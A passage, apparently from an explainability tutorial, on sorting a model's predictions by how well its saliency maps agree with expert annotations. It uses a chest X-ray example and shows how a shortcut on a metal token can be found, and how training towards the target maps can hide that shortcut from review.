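Researchers who measure plausibility also need to decide whose expectations count. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models that explain their own answers, criticises scoring an explanation by its closeness to a single human one, because this ignores differences in expertise and the possibility of several valid explanations. The same criticism applies to a target map drawn by one radiologist, which may mean little to a patient and may differ from one drawn by another radiologist.

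### Sorting cases for review

Agreement scores can also be useful for sorting individual predictions, rather than for measuring quality. *Shared Interest* (2021), by Boggust and colleagues, sorts predictions by their agreement scores and by whether the model was correct. The researchers found eight recurring patterns of behaviour this way, in both image and text models.

A simplified version with four groups shows how this could work for chest X-rays:

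| | Map mostly inside the lungs | Map mostly outside the lungs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis correct | Probably low priority | Check for a shortcut |
| Diagnosis wrong | Check for confusion between diseases | Check for a misleading object or marking |

A low score here is a reason to look at the image rather than reject the model. If the top right group contains many X-rays with a bright spot on the same metal token, a reviewer can remove the token from those images and see whether the predictions change. Reviewers can find shortcuts this way that they had not anticipated, but they can miss some because the gradient at a clearly visible token may be 0 even when the model depends on the token.

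Training towards the target could make this kind of sorting much less informative. If the loss pushes every map into the lungs, nearly all the X-rays end up in the left-hand column, including any that the model still classifies by the token. A hospital that wants to use agreement to find suspicious cases therefore has a reason to leave agreement out of the training loss, or at least to measure it on a type of map that training did not target.
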